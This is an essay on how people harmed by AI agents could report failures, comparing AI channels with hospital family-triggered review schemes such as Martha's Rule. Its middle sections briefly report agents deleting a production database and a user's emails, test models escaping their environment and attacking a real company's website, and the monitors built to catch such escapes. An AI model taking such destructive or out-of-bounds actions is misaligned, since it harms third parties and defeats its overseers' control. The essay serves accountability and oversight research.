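# How people affected by AI agents can report failures in time

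## What a channel for affected people is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects, such as sending messages, changing bookings or driving a car, without a person approving each step. An agent's mistake can harm someone who neither runs it nor chose to use it, and that person may be the first to know. A channel is a way for such a person's concern to reach someone who can act on it. Hospitals have built such channels for patients and their families. The idea is newer for AI agents, and most existing reporting routes serve customers or specialists.

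Suppose you have a seat on a Friday evening flight. A travel company runs an AI agent that handles changes for its customers, and one of them, a stranger with your surname, asks it to cancel her trip. The agent finds and cancels your reservation instead. The airline's system accepts the request, the stranger gets a confirmation, and the company's log lists the task as completed, but you don't find out until you reach the check-in desk.

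The developer is the organisation that built the model or the agent, and is called the vendor when it hosts the model for others. The travel company is the operator because it set the agent to work and controls its task and permissions. The stranger who gave the instruction is the user. You are an affected person, meaning anyone whose interests an agent's action touches, whether or not they use the agent or know that it exists. The roles can overlap. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer to tidy their own inbox is both user and operator, and is also an affected person if the agent deletes the wrong email.

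*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses a similar case to argue that an operator can hold a complete technical trace of what its agent did, which helps whoever can read it, while the passenger has no notice of the action, no reference number for it and no way to get it corrected.

### Four kinds of channel

At that desk, you might want your seat back before the gate closes, a refund, a public record of what happened, or a fix to the software. Different channels serve these purposes, and a channel that serves one well may be useless for the others.

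| Channel | Who may use it | What it sets off | How fast it has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent review | The affected person or someone close to them | A prompt check by people outside the team responsible | Minutes or hours, while someone can still stop the harm |
| Incident report | Anyone who saw or suffered the event | A record for others to learn from or act on | Before the same thing happens to somebody else |
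| Complaint or appeal | The person whose case it is | A decision on that one case | While a remedy is still worth having |
| Flaw disclosure | In practice, mostly researchers and security specialists | A fix to the system | Before the flaw does further damage |

The pattern for urgent review comes from medicine, where England's Martha's Rule lets a patient's family call in a separate clinical team. For your flight, the equivalent would be a number you could call from the airport. The person who picked up would not report to the travel company's booking team, and could suspend the agent's access and restore the seat. The caller needs a reason for worry but does not have to prove a fault first.

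An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, sent so that others can learn from it or act on it. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) found that no mechanism yet committed governments or companies to respond to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that regulators collect mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Neither arrangement would help someone who needs a failure fixed immediately, such as a traveler about to miss a flight.

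Complaints and appeals concern the complainant's own case. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) separates recourse, which halts a harm, from repair, which corrects it. For you, recourse would mean stopping the agent before it cancels the return flight too, and repair would mean getting the outbound seat back. Public documents about agents rarely describe either. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63, mostly research papers, and found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 30 clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was a general work on contestable AI that didn't involve a running agent. One person did most of the coding. Research papers also have no particular reason to describe a complaints desk, so operators may have built channels that the count misses.

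Flaw disclosure deals with flaws rather than incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour of a system that lets it violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. Your lost seat is an incident, while the agent's matching of reservations by surname is a flaw that existed before anybody lost a seat.

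In 2025, Shayne Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a system of third-party flaw disclosure, a standard way for people outside the developer to report flaws. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a legal and policy overview, a taxonomy of existing disclosure methods and a sample workflow, with a worksheet for the reporter to fill in. The proposal is modelled on software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker, who patches it. FLARE-AI, the later project, turns the idea into working software. A reporter answers as few as six required questions, and the system can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security bodies and databases at once.

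FLARE-AI's design suits people who study AI systems, although an affected person could use it because it accepts incidents as well as flaws and allows anonymous reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the access route (website, programming interface or embedded product) and the location. A passenger knows only the location. The project drew on 49 experts from developers, safety organisations, security coordinators, incident databases, universities, bug-bounty platforms and policy bodies, but none of these groups was made up of people harmed by an AI system. Security researchers tested it by refiling flaws they had already found. Even specialists struggle with current reporting systems. Across 12 of them, forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymity, and many AI researchers did not know that the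 OpenAI and Anthropic routes existed.

A second limit, according to Dai and colleagues, is that flaw disclosure usually resolves problems one report at a time. Their own scheme, aggregated individual reporting, pools many people's experiences of one system to find what no single report shows.

Staff whistleblowing and chatbot rating buttons fall outside all four kinds. A staff whistleblower has access to documents and colleagues and mainly needs protection from an employer, whereas an affected person has no inside access and often no relationship with the company. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's answer are visible only to users and rate a product, and nobody is obliged to investigate when a user presses one.

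### Hard cases at the border

The first group of affected people is users harmed by their own agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta. Both victims count as affected people because the definition depends on whose interests the action affects. But they have advantages that you lack in the airport example: they know that an agent acted, they know which one, and they can usually switch it off. They still lack redress, which, according to the same paper, depends on slow and subjective human review, sometimes of records that the agent may have been able to alter. Much of the practical advice to operators covers only this group. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), for instance, recommends automated alerts and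 a reporting mechanism for users.

A chatbot user's relative is harder to classify. Dai and colleagues include users' loved ones among the people entitled to report, and one of their sample reports comes from someone whose partner has been told by a model for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". A chatbot that only talks is not strictly an agent, since its effects pass through the person reading. But the relative is in the position that hospital schemes are designed for, because they know what the person is normally like and can see a change over days, but have no access to the record. Unlike in the airport case, the user may not want anyone else to report or to read the conversation. A channel can take the relative's account without disclosing anything in return, but it probably can't do more without the user's consent.

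A company whose server an agent overloads with requests also belongs among the affected. Although it is an organisation and can block the traffic, it never agreed to bear the load. Its reports will contain timestamps and network addresses, whereas a passenger's would describe what happened. They may also be the only reports available when someone runs an agent on their own machine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that no intermediary can watch such an agent, and that the parties it deals with could report problems instead.

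### The argument in six premises

The case for building channels for affected people rests on six claims, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Affected people notice failures that operators miss. This is false if nearly everything they could report already shows up in the operator's own records, or if the harm is as invisible to them as to everyone else.

2. They can find someone to tell. The difficulty here is attribution, linking an observed action to the agent, account and operator behind it. If most people in your position never learn that an agent was involved, the premise fails before anyone looks for a phone number.

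3. Enough of them do so. Uptake is the share of people with reason to use a channel who do use it. Very low uptake would defeat the premise. So could lopsided uptake, with the confident speaking up while those who bear most of the harm stay silent.

4. Their reports are informative, singly or together. A report has signal quality to the extent that it changes the probability that a real and serious failure has occurred. Suppose reports arrive just as often when nothing is wrong, and aggregation (combining many reports about one system) brings out no pattern either: then the channel produces noise.

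5. The receiver acts. Responsiveness means acknowledging a report, investigating it, acting on it and telling the reporter the result. An unread inbox would refute the premise, and so would prompt, courteous replies after which nothing changes.

6. The action comes soon enough to reduce harm. Some agents will do all their damage in seconds. If nobody can undo that damage and nobody else is in line to suffer it, a report helps no one.

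A single report can rescue a single person only if all six hold in that case. If each held four times in five, independently of the rest, all six would hold together about one time in four (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). These figures are only an illustration, but they show how a scheme can look sound at every step and still rescue few people. Protecting the next person is less demanding. Reports from a handful of passengers out of hundreds may be enough to expose the surname fault, and "soon enough" means before the next cancellation, which may allow days instead of the hour you had.

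Research on AI has tested little of this directly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found limited work on how to support voluntary reports from the public, including how people without technical knowledge could make them.

### The case for relying on operators' own monitoring

People who hold the main rival view agree that failures need to be caught, but they expect software to catch more of them, and sooner, than affected people would by reporting them. They think premise 1 is mostly false, premise 6 is usually false, and an operator would do more good by spending the money for a reporting desk on better monitoring software.

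McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted "police patrols", in which overseers look for problems themselves, with "fire alarms", in which they respond when someone else reports one. Congress has tended to prefer fire alarms, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) recounts, partly because patrolling is tedious and wins few votes. Automation changes that calculation because programs can do the tedious work of reading logs.

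Automated monitoring has performed impressively in recent cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it ends the task, alerts a human and blocks the action before it runs, which is earlier than any affected person could report a harm. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions in five months. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that less than 0.1 percent of that traffic escaped monitoring. Human reports also cost money to handle. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined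 Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and linked the large share of human-reported incidents in the company's generative AI services to more reassignment between teams.

The best-known figure on the other side comes from the same study, in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that automated detection is necessary but insufficient. It is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it looks, because the humans included Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the services were also still in development or preview, many monitors had been adapted from older kinds of software, and monitoring has improved a great deal since early 2024.

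Gaps in coverage are a stronger objection. A monitor catches misbehaviour only in the traffic it covers, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had reached real outside systems; it dates the earliest incidents to April. One model had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which adds that Anthropic notified everyone affected. The tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses on released models, so the three-month delay shows how long a failure can last without monitoring but is weak evidence of how well the monitors work. A company affected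 in April could have shortened the delay if it had noticed the failure and known whom to call.

Even complete monitoring would miss other failures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that an agent's downstream effects can be invisible to the company deploying it. In the cancelled booking, the agent had permission for every step in the log, and the last entry reports success. A monitor that compared the stranger's name and itinerary with the reservation might have caught the error, and an operator should build that check. But if the details had matched closely enough, the only evidence of failure would have been that you still meant to fly, and the travel company had no record of that.

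The rival view is therefore stronger when the misconduct is visible in what the agent does, such as trying to escape a test environment, than when the failure depends on what the action means to someone outside. How the money should be split depends on how many serious failures are of the second kind. OpenAI's comparison cannot show this, because employees looking at their own company's agents see much the same material as the monitor. A useful count would record who first noticed each serious failure and list outsiders separately from staff and customers.

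## How families can call for an urgent review in hospital

Family-activated rapid response is a hospital scheme that lets patients or relatives call a rapid response team when they fear the patient is getting worse. The team is separate from the ward's own staff and usually consists of nurses and doctors with intensive care training. Before these schemes, only staff could call the team to a ward, so a relative who thought they had missed something had to raise it with the same staff again.

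### From Pittsburgh to Martha's Rule

UPMC Shadyside, a hospital in Pittsburgh, launched one of the first schemes, Condition H (for "help"), in 2005. It drew on the case of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2001 after her mother repeatedly warned staff that something was wrong. Queensland followed in 2013 with Ryan's Rule, named after Ryan Saunders, a small boy who died in 2007 of an infection that hospital staff had not diagnosed. Under Ryan's Rule, a worried family speaks first to a nurse or doctor and then to the nurse in charge. If they are still worried, they phone a statewide health line and ask for a review. In England, the Royal Berkshire Hospital in Reading began Call 4 Concern around 2010. It let relatives phone the critical care outreach team, whose nurses visit patients on ordinary wards.

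These were local or regional efforts, and England got a national scheme only after the death of Martha Mills. Martha was 13 when she fell off her bike and injured her pancreas. In hospital she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and she died in 2021. Staff did not respond when her family told them she was getting worse. A coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for what became Martha's Rule.

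NHS England, which runs England's public health service, began testing ways for families to raise concerns in seven regional pilots in 2023. It started Martha's Rule at 143 hospital sites in May 2024, and in April 2025 began extending it to every other site that treats acutely ill inpatients. A contract requires all NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, to have the scheme in place by 31 March 2027, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards*. Maternity units joined in June 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. The rest of the United Kingdom has moved more slowly. In September 2025 Wales was introducing a similar scheme, Scotland was running pilots and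 Northern Ireland had no immediate plans, according to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*.

### What happens when someone calls

NHS England's *Martha's Rule* sets out the rule's three components. First, staff ask every patient at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer in a structured way. Second, any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient if colleagues are not responding to a concern. Third, patients, families and carers can ask for the same review, and the hospital has to advertise how to do so.

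Suppose your father is recovering from an operation. On Sunday evening he is confused and hasn't eaten his dinner, which isn't like him. You tell the nurse, who checks his temperature and blood pressure, finds nothing alarming and says he is probably tired. An hour later he seems worse.

You can call at this point if you are worried that your father's condition is deteriorating and feel that the ward isn't dealing with it. You don't need a diagnosis or an abnormal reading. NHS England's definition of deterioration includes refusing to eat and a change in mental state as possible signs. You are expected to have spoken to the ward first, but you don't need its permission to phone. The review covers whether he is getting worse now, which is a narrower question than a second opinion on his diagnosis or treatment plan would address.

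Each hospital has its own number for requesting an urgent review, as there is no national one. You can find it on a poster, on the hospital's website or by asking staff. Who answers depends on the hospital, because the core standards let each trust decide its own processes and job titles. Frampton's *Martha's Rule* describes the aim as access at any hour to a rapid review by a separate critical care team.

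Triage, the sorting of calls by urgency and kind, is also decided locally. The standards require a clinician who is skilled in assessing deterioration and not directly responsible for your father's continuing care. That clinician can examine him or arrange for a more suitable colleague to do so, and must consider both your concern and his overall condition. If you had called about a delayed scan or confusion over his discharge, the team might have dealt with it or directed you to another service.

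National records show that a review may lead to blood tests or scans, antibiotics, fluids, oxygen, an operation, or a move to intensive care or a specialist hospital. Sometimes the result is a decision that intensive care would not help and that the patient should have end-of-life care. Often the reviewer only gives advice and writes it down. The standards don't list treatments that the reviewer may order alone, so a hospital can meet the standards even if its reviewer has to persuade somebody else to act.

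Staff should record what you said, use it in decisions about the patient's care, and tell you the outcome. Each month the hospital also tells NHS England how many calls it received, who made them, whether they concerned acute deterioration (a rapid worsening from the patient's usual state), and what happened next. For any scheme meant to work in time, it matters that the standards ask for a prompt review but set no limit in minutes, and that the national release for March 2026 has no figures on how long callers waited.

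### Calls and their results

Hospitals reported 13,481 calls between September 2024 and the end of March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). Nearly three-quarters came through the family and carer route. A later total covers calls up to the end of May.

| | September 2024 to March 2026 | September 2024 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 13,481 | 16,160 |
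| About acute deterioration | 4,336 (32%) | 4,986 (31%) |
| of which: transfer of care | 574 | 664 |
| of which: other change in treatment | 1,930 | 2,301 |
| of which: advice only | 1,832 | 2,021 |
| Not about acute deterioration | 9,145 | 11,174 |

About three in five of the deterioration calls therefore led to a change in the patient's care. Hospitals classify their own calls after the review, when they already know what the reviewer found.

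Of the 9,145 other calls up to March, 3,340 raised a clinical concern, such as a medication problem or a late investigation, and 3,360 were about communication, including plans for discharge. Hospitals classed 1,014 as non-clinical, about one in thirteen of all calls.

### Would families swamp the teams?

Clinicians have worried from the start that relatives would call the rapid response team so often, and for such minor reasons, that it would be busy when a patient was dying elsewhere. The worry is reasonable, because the teams are small, families are frightened, and nobody screens the calls beforehand.

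Cincinnati Children's Hospital provides an early test. Brady, Zix and colleagues (2015), in *Developing and evaluating the success of a family activated medical emergency team*, counted 83 family calls in about six years, or a little more than one a month. Family calls made up 2.9 percent of all calls to the team. Two reviews of the wider literature also gave little support to the fear of a flood: Gill, Leslie and Marshall (2016), in *The Impact of Implementation of Family-Initiated Escalation of Care*, and Albutt, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Is there a role for patients and their relatives*.

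A much larger test is now under way in England, where 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls in March 2026, including 156 from staff. That is between five and six calls per site, or about 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, based on roughly 1.5 million admissions a month nationally.

The rate per admission understates the load that full coverage would bring. Some hospitals had the scheme only on certain wards, while the 1.5 million covers the whole country. English admission figures also include people who go home the same day as their procedure and so have little time to deteriorate on a ward. The figure per site doesn't depend on admissions, but it would also rise as more wards joined.

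Monthly calls also nearly doubled, from 609 in March 2025 to 1,180 in March 2026. Much of the increase came from new sites, but calls per reporting site also rose by about 30 percent. Healthcare Today reported a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, or seven or eight per site if about 220 sites took part. Only about a third of the public had heard of the scheme in September 2025, so low awareness may be limiting calls. But even if calls tripled from their March 2026 level, an average site would get about one every two days.

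Averages can obscure problems at individual hospitals. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse describes a trust that had run its own version of the scheme for six years. For most of that time, the trust received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real concerns about a patient. As Martha's Rule became better known, the nurse's team began to get more calls about complaints, waiting times and other matters the scheme was not meant to handle. The nurse still supports the scheme, but wants clearer expectations, somewhere else to send those callers, and support for staff who handle difficult conversations.

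That is one person's account of one trust, but the national totals also support it. In the first 18 months, 33 percent of calls concerned acute deterioration, according to figures in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*. Subtracting those figures from the totals to May leaves about 3,860 calls for the following three months, and only 24 percent of those concerned acute deterioration. This estimate is rough because hospitals can revise earlier returns, and NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one report with another. Still, a fall that large is consistent with the nurse's description.

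Over the same three months, though, transfers of care rose from an average of 29 a month to about 47, even as the mix of calls seems to have become less urgent. A team gains from that trade-off only if it has time to answer every call, and so far most teams seem to have had enough time. Seven trusts that tried the scheme in emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026 received 69 calls in total and needed no additional clinical staff.

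The call rates seen so far therefore have not borne out the fear that calls would swamp the service. The remaining risk is that a well-publicised emergency line can gradually become the place where people take every grievance, especially if the ordinary complaints route is poor.

### Whether the schemes save lives

It is much less certain whether the schemes reduce deaths. Neither of the two reviews found a clear effect. Most of the studies they cover report how many people called and what happened to the patients, but have no comparison group to show what would have happened without the scheme. The English figures are far larger but also lack a comparison group.

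Public claims have gone further than this. NHS England described 524 transfers in the first 18 months as "potentially life-saving". The BBC's headline in September 2025 dropped "potentially" and reported "hundreds of lives saved".

The word "potentially" is important here, because the count includes some patients who would have lived without the call. A ward doctor might have ordered the same transfer two hours later with no harm done. Other patients die in spite of the move. The number of lives that transfers save is

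lives saved = transfers × (chance of death without the call − chance of death with it),

with both chances averaged over the patients who moved. Nobody has measured the difference in brackets. If calling cut the chance of death by 2 percentage points on average, the 574 transfers up to March would amount to about 11 lives. If it cut the chance by 20 points, they would amount to about 115. Both percentages are made up, and the published data fit either one.

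The category is also broader than it sounds. Of those 574 transfers, hospitals recorded 200 as moves to intensive care or high dependency units, which monitor patients more closely than a ward does. Another 203 were referrals for specialist input or moves to a specialist ward, 55 were moves to a specialist centre, 38 were to an "enhanced level" of care and 78 were recorded as "other". NHS England also counts calls, so one patient may be counted several times, although its press release refers to patients.

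The "potentially life-saving" count can also miss lives saved. It includes only patients who were transferred, so it leaves out a patient with sepsis who was saved by prompt antibiotics on the ward. A family's call might also make a ward team more attentive the next time a relative speaks up, which no record of calls would capture. So the true number of lives saved could be lower or higher than a cautious reading of the transfers suggests. Most deterioration calls were about patients whose early warning score, a number that staff compute from vital signs, would not have prompted a review. This makes it more plausible that the calls got patients help sooner, but it doesn't show how much sooner.

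*Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) is the first independent evaluation of the scheme. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes studied three trusts in detail, surveyed the public and reviewed existing evidence. Patients, families and staff told the researchers that the scheme helped them be heard when they were worried. This is evidence of how people experienced the scheme. The evaluation did not try to settle whether the scheme reduces deaths, and could not have shown an effect with three trusts and no comparison group.

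A three-year national evaluation, which began in July 2026, will analyse outcomes, staffing, resources and how the scheme works in practice. Some sites began in 2024 and others in 2025 or later, so researchers can check whether outcomes improved earlier at the sites that started first. The comparison will be imperfect because the early sites opted in and may have been unusually keen on patient safety. It will also have to rely on past data, because every trust should have the scheme by spring 2027.

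Even a good evaluation may find no change in overall hospital deaths. If every one of the roughly 47 transfers a month in spring 2026 had saved a life, that would still be about three lives per 100,000 admissions, and a bad flu season could easily hide a change of that size. A narrower measure is more likely to detect a benefit. Researchers could look at how ill patients are when they reach intensive care, or how often patients' hearts stop on ordinary wards. They could also ask clinicians to judge from the notes whether help came sooner than it otherwise would have, without telling them whether a family called. Until someone does this kind of work, it is fair to conclude that family calls often lead to changes in care, but that the effect of those changes on survival is unknown.

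### What could carry over to AI agents

Hospitals have shown that an institution can let outsiders trigger an urgent review without being overwhelmed by calls. Four features of their systems could help people harmed by AI agents, although each needs some adjustment.

The first is a single, obvious phone number. Each hospital can have its own number because families know which hospital the patient is in and can read the number on a poster there. The passenger with the cancelled seat may not know which operator to contact or where to find its number. Queensland's system is a closer model because families can ring one line wherever in the state the patient is. A shared line for agents would need someone to run it and a way to find the right operator.

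Callers also need to be able to reach the urgent line without anyone's permission. Martha's Rule lets the ward try to solve the problem first, but does not let it block the call. An operator could reasonably ask the passenger to try customer service before ringing the urgent line. It should not require customer service's permission for the call, because a fault that customer service had failed to recognise would then never reach the urgent line.

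Martha's Rule requires only modest independence, which makes it fairly easy to copy. The reviewer must not be directly responsible for the patient's care, but normally works for the same hospital. At a travel company, the same arrangement would help when a team is attached to its own judgement. It would help less when the company wants to keep a fault quiet, and the reviewer would then probably have to work for someone else.

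The last feature is the power to change course. When you call about your father, staff examine him and change his treatment only if they find a reason to. A mistaken call takes up some of a nurse's time. But if a call automatically shut down a booking agent, a mistaken or malicious one could strand hundreds of other travelers. An operator that wants to accept calls on slight evidence, as hospitals do, should therefore promise a quick review first and give the reviewer the authority to freeze one booking, or the whole agent if the fault seems general.

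A hospital also has the advantage of being a defined site with a limited number of beds, where almost every caller has a connection to a patient. An AI agent can affect people anywhere, and strangers or automated programs could call its reporting line thousands of times. The English rate of 0.8 calls per 1,000 admissions therefore can't be used to predict how many calls an agent's operator would get.

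Hospitals also have trained staff in the building at night. The emergency department pilot needed no extra clinicians because people who could assess a deteriorating patient were already at work. A company that adopted an agent to cut its booking staff may have nobody on duty who understands bookings and can overrule the software. In that case, it would have to hire people who can.

A hospital reviewer's most useful source of evidence is the patient. A nurse who doubts the chart can go to the bedside, talk to your father and see that he is confused. Someone reviewing the cancelled flight has only the agent's log and the caller's conflicting account, so they have to contact the airline for its record or reach the other passenger to find out who is right.

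## What affected people notice and what they cannot see

People can't report a failure they haven't detected. Here, detecting a failure means suspecting, even without proof, that something has gone wrong, and having that suspicion because of signs the failure produced. If you worry that your father isn't himself, you have detected something even if you can't name the illness. A passenger who complains after every flight hasn't detected a booking fault just because one complaint happens to coincide with it.

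An affected person may have up to three kinds of information. They may see the harm directly, as when the airline tells you at check-in that you have no seat. They may know what is normal for them. For example, you know that you still meant to fly, and that your father doesn't usually leave his dinner. They may also know that an AI agent caused the harm, though you wouldn't know that at the check-in desk. Detection depends mostly on the first two, while knowing that an agent was involved matters more for working out whom to tell.

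Premise 1 asks for more than detection, however. Affected people have to notice some failures that the operator misses, or notice them sooner.

### Patients whose scores raised no alarm

Hospitals offer the best test of this because they have their own monitoring. A high enough early warning score triggers a review whether or not anyone is worried, so researchers can ask whether the score would have triggered one anyway when someone calls under Martha's Rule.

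The score usually would not have triggered a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls that they classed as acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81 percent), the score was too low to trigger a review, according to NHS England. Of those 1,816 calls, 1,248 (69 percent) led to a change in the patient's care, with 254 leading to a transfer of care and 994 to some other change in treatment. Figures running to May 2026 give almost the same percentages.

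*Martha's Rule: what are we detecting?* (Blackwood, 2026) suggests that patients may sense something is wrong before any measurement changes. Relatives may pick up signs that the score captures poorly, such as changes in the patient's mental state, colour, movement or speech. Nobody has yet established which of these explains the English figures.

The other 439 calls concerned patients whose scores would have triggered a review, and 360 of those calls led to a change in care. In these cases the monitoring had probably worked and the response had been slow or inadequate. The calls may have helped the patients, but they are not evidence that families notice problems the scores miss.

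Some of the callers were staff. NHS England doesn't break down the 1,816 calls by caller, but staff made 27 percent of all deterioration calls between September 2024 and March 2026, and probably nearer a third in the later months. If calls from staff and families had similar results, patients and relatives accounted for roughly 800 of the 1,248.

A "change" in treatment can also be just a test or scan. These made up 444 of the 1,303 changes short of a transfer that hospitals recorded under the categories introduced in June 2025, and some presumably found nothing.

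Selection is a more serious problem. The 81 percent covers only patients about whom somebody called, and only calls that the hospital later judged to be about deterioration. People have most reason to call when nobody is responding, which is more likely when the score is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients deteriorate and the score flags 900 of them. Staff respond well to nearly all of those 900, so only 10 of their families call. The score misses the other 100 patients, and 40 of their families call. Then 40 of the 50 calls, or 80 percent, are about patients the score missed, even though it flagged 90 percent of those who deteriorated. The other 60 patients it missed don't appear in the data because nobody called about them.

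So we can't tell from the English figures how often families outperform the score, and NHS England warns against using them to compare methods of raising the alarm. But the figures are still enough to support premise 1 in hospitals, because in many hundreds of cases people at the bedside raised concerns when the score had not triggered an alert, and clinicians then found something worth doing.

Studying patients instead of Martha's Rule calls can give a less favourable picture. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* followed 12 patients, across two hospital sites, whose high scores showed that they were seriously ill. Only one patient's notes mentioned a relative's concern. The sample is tiny, and relatives may have raised concerns that nobody wrote down. But the figures on Martha's Rule calls mostly leave out patients like these,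 whom the score had already flagged.

### Asking every parent

One way to avoid the selection problem is to ask everybody, so that worried people don't have to come forward. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, describe a study at a Melbourne hospital where staff in the emergency department and children's wards asked the adult with each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* contrasts this with schemes such as Ryan's Rule, which rely on the family to start the process.

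Over 26 months the researchers collected nearly 190,000 answers from more than 24,000 hospital visits. In about a fifth of the visits, the adult said yes at least once. In those visits, 6.9 percent of the children went to intensive care, compared with 1.8 percent in the other visits.

The researchers expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio here is (0.069 ÷ 0.931) ÷ (0.018 ÷ 0.982), or about 4. Some of that gap exists because worried parents tend to have visibly sicker children, which staff can also see. The study therefore adjusted for age, urgency on arrival, abnormal vital signs and several other factors. This lowered the odds ratio to 1.72 (95 percent confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11), according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on Don't Forget the Bubbles,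 a website for children's doctors. Parents' worry thus added information that wasn't on the chart, though much of what worried them was already there. After the adjustment, Mills and colleagues found that worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign was.

In 1,898 cases, the record contained both a worried adult and an abnormal vital sign. The worry came first in only 19 percent of them, by a median of 7.3 hours, which is ample time to start treatment. In the rest, the abnormal reading came first or at the same time. The percentages above also imply that about 350 of the roughly 680 children who went to intensive care had an adult who never reported being worried.

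The study has other limits. Staff recorded an answer in only a third of eligible visits, and they may have asked more often when they were already uneasy. The researchers didn't adjust for long-term illness. A parent's recorded worry may have made doctors readier to move a child to intensive care, which would strengthen the association even if the parent had noticed nothing extra.

The same question seems to reveal less about older patients. *Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness* (Park, Crabtree and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,962 hospital visits by people aged 65 and over at the same health service. When the patient or caregiver was concerned, the odds of intensive care were only slightly higher (adjusted odds ratio 1.21), while the odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.44. Death may be the better measure in this group, because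 doctors send fewer of the oldest patients to intensive care even though more of them die.

### Reading your own record

A parent at the bedside watches the child and knows what the child is normally like. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have to work from a written record, if they can get one, so research on patients who read their own medical notes is a closer comparison. Like the travel company's log in the cancelled booking, a medical note can be complete and internally consistent but wrong about the person it describes.

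*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems that had put doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21 percent) believed they had found a mistake, not counting spelling and typing errors. Of those, 42 percent considered the mistake serious.

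The researchers then classified 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients called very serious. Of these, 98 concerned diagnoses, 85 medical history, and 50 medications or allergies. In 24 cases the patient said that the note recorded a conversation that never happened or advice that was never given, and in 12 the note had the wrong side of the body. Another 23 patients had found notes about somebody else. One wrote that a transplant centre had mixed up their records with those of a patient of the same name, the same kind of error as the surname match that made you lose your seat.

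The doctors who wrote these notes had not corrected them, and Bell and colleagues report that hospitals almost never check notes systematically. The patient had the missing information because they knew which foot hurt, whether they still drank, and what the doctor had said.

However, nobody checked the patients' reports against the facts. Some may reflect a disagreement with the doctor, and only 22 percent of the people invited answered the survey. Estimates from other groups vary widely. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12 percent) reported errors, compared with 48 percent in *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey of 6,157 people in four countries. Some independent evidence supports the most surprising complaints. Bell and colleagues cite a study that compared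 doctors' notes with audio recordings of visits by trained people posing as patients, and some findings in the notes had no basis in the visit.

Patients also report specific errors without being surveyed. For several years, people in the Swedish region of Uppsala could attach comments to their health record notes for staff to see. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026) found that 590 of 1,655 comments pointed out what the patient considered an error or omission, or disputed a claim. One patient wrote that the injury was to the left foot, not the right.

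Patients who can't open their notes can't find the mistakes in them, however well they know their own history. In the American survey, 10 percent of patients who had read one note had found a mistake, compared with 27 percent of those who had read four or more. The second figure is higher partly because more notes contain more mistakes.

### Intrusions that the victims missed

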